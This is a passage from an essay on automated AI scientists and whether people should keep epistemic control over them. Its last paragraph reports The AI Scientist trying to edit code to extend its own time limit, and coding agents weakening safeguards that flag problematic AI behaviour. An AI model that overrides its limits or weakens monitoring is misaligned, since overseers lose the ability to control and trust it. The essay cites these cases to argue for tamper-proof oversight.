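King's own account gives this side a good deal of support. He grants that people are still better at finding questions that are important as well as tractable. He also writes that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent", and that nobody has yet worked out how a machine could change that language and invent concepts its designers never specified. To reach the higher levels of autonomy, he says, systems will have to change how they represent a problem, invent new kinds of experiment and recognise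 when an instrument is inadequate, and longer chains of agents will not be enough. These are new abilities, so it is a stretch to call them integration.

Adam's mistake about BCY1 is a small example of the difference. More reliable robots and better connections between Adam's eight components would have produced the same wrong answer with greater confidence. Adam needed a way to represent that a gene can affect growth by controlling a signal.

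A language model can describe an enzyme, a signal or a contaminated sample in ordinary English, and it can define a new term if it needs one. This gave FutureHouse's Robin a vastly larger hypothesis space than Adam's. But Adam could deduce from its model exactly which strain should grow on which food if a hypothesis was true, while "this drug may help these cells" is a much looser prediction. King wants future systems to get both advantages by combining language models with formal logic and probability, which is a problem of integration.

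The harder task for language models is probably noticing that the existing concepts have failed. Robin's workflow does little to prompt this, because it just removes a drug that fails the test from the list. To do more, a system would have to treat a run of failures as possible evidence that phagocytosis was the wrong target, and then propose something outside the list.

Choosing questions is easier to break down. Part of it is predicting which answers would be most useful to other scientists, which a machine could learn to do from past research. Another part is judging what matters to people. FutureHouse chose a disease that threatens the sight of 1.5 million Americans. A system told only to reduce blindness might have chosen the same disease from public health statistics, which would put the system at Level 4. Somebody would still have had to choose the goal of reducing blindness, but that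 decision doesn't require expertise in retinal cells.

### Should people stay in control?

People might have good reasons not to let machines run the whole loop, even if machines could. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described part of the difficulty in a 2009 article on computer simulation. He called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Some processes are opaque to every human because they have too many steps for anyone to follow. Humphreys distinguished a fully automated science, which people could leave to its own standards, from the present mixture of people and machines, in which people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

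The systems differ in how opaque they are. Adam recorded its reasoning in a logical language, as more than 10,000 linked units that connect 6.6 million measurements to the relevant hypotheses. Finch leaves a notebook of code that another analyst can read and run. Because the data were available, a person could reanalyse them and get 1.75 where Finch had 7.5. Robin's ranking of drugs is harder to examine because the judge's preferences come from a neural network, which nobody can read in this way.

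Epistemic control here means being able to find out what a conclusion rests on, test it and overrule it. A person can be part of the loop without having this control. For example, someone who skims a Kosmos report and approves it has not checked the 42,000 lines of code behind it. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026) similarly argues that the difficulty is less whether people remain present than how they can stay meaningfully engaged with opaque systems.

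*How Scientists Are Brought Back into Science* (2020), by the philosopher Mieke Boon, gives a more basic reason for keeping scientists. Boon argues that machine learning seems able to replace them only to people who think that knowledge is a pattern in data and that human contributions make it worse. In Boon's view, scientists make models as tools for thinking about particular problems. They have to decide what a model is for, which concepts describe the phenomenon and whether the model suits its purpose.

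Using beads in Robin's experiment is an example of such a decision. The test is useful only if cells that swallow more beads would also swallow more debris in a living eye. FutureHouse's researchers made that judgement when they replaced the material Robin had recommended. Boon's argument shows that somebody must make such judgements for the results to be useful, but not that only people can make them well. A current language model could give a reasonable account of how beads differ from real debris.

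Carefully checking every step would also slow a system like the A-Lab to roughly the speed of the person checking, who may not be very good at it. The experts who trained Robin's judge, for example, often contradicted their own earlier choices. If machines come to make fewer mistakes than their supervisors, there will be less and less reason, on grounds of accuracy alone, for people to approve each step. It would make more sense to check a random sample of conclusions thoroughly and have another laboratory repeat the important ones.

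Human control also matters for reasons other than accuracy. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power, automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Someone has to be responsible for what an automated laboratory makes, however accurate it is. King's levels describe how a system operates, not how capable it is, so they allow for a laboratory that closely supervises a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons.

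King's design for an AI scientist includes a component that limits what the system may do and another that records every important decision. Early experience suggests that the system must not be able to change either one. When one of The AI Scientist's experiments ran past its time limit in 2024, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.
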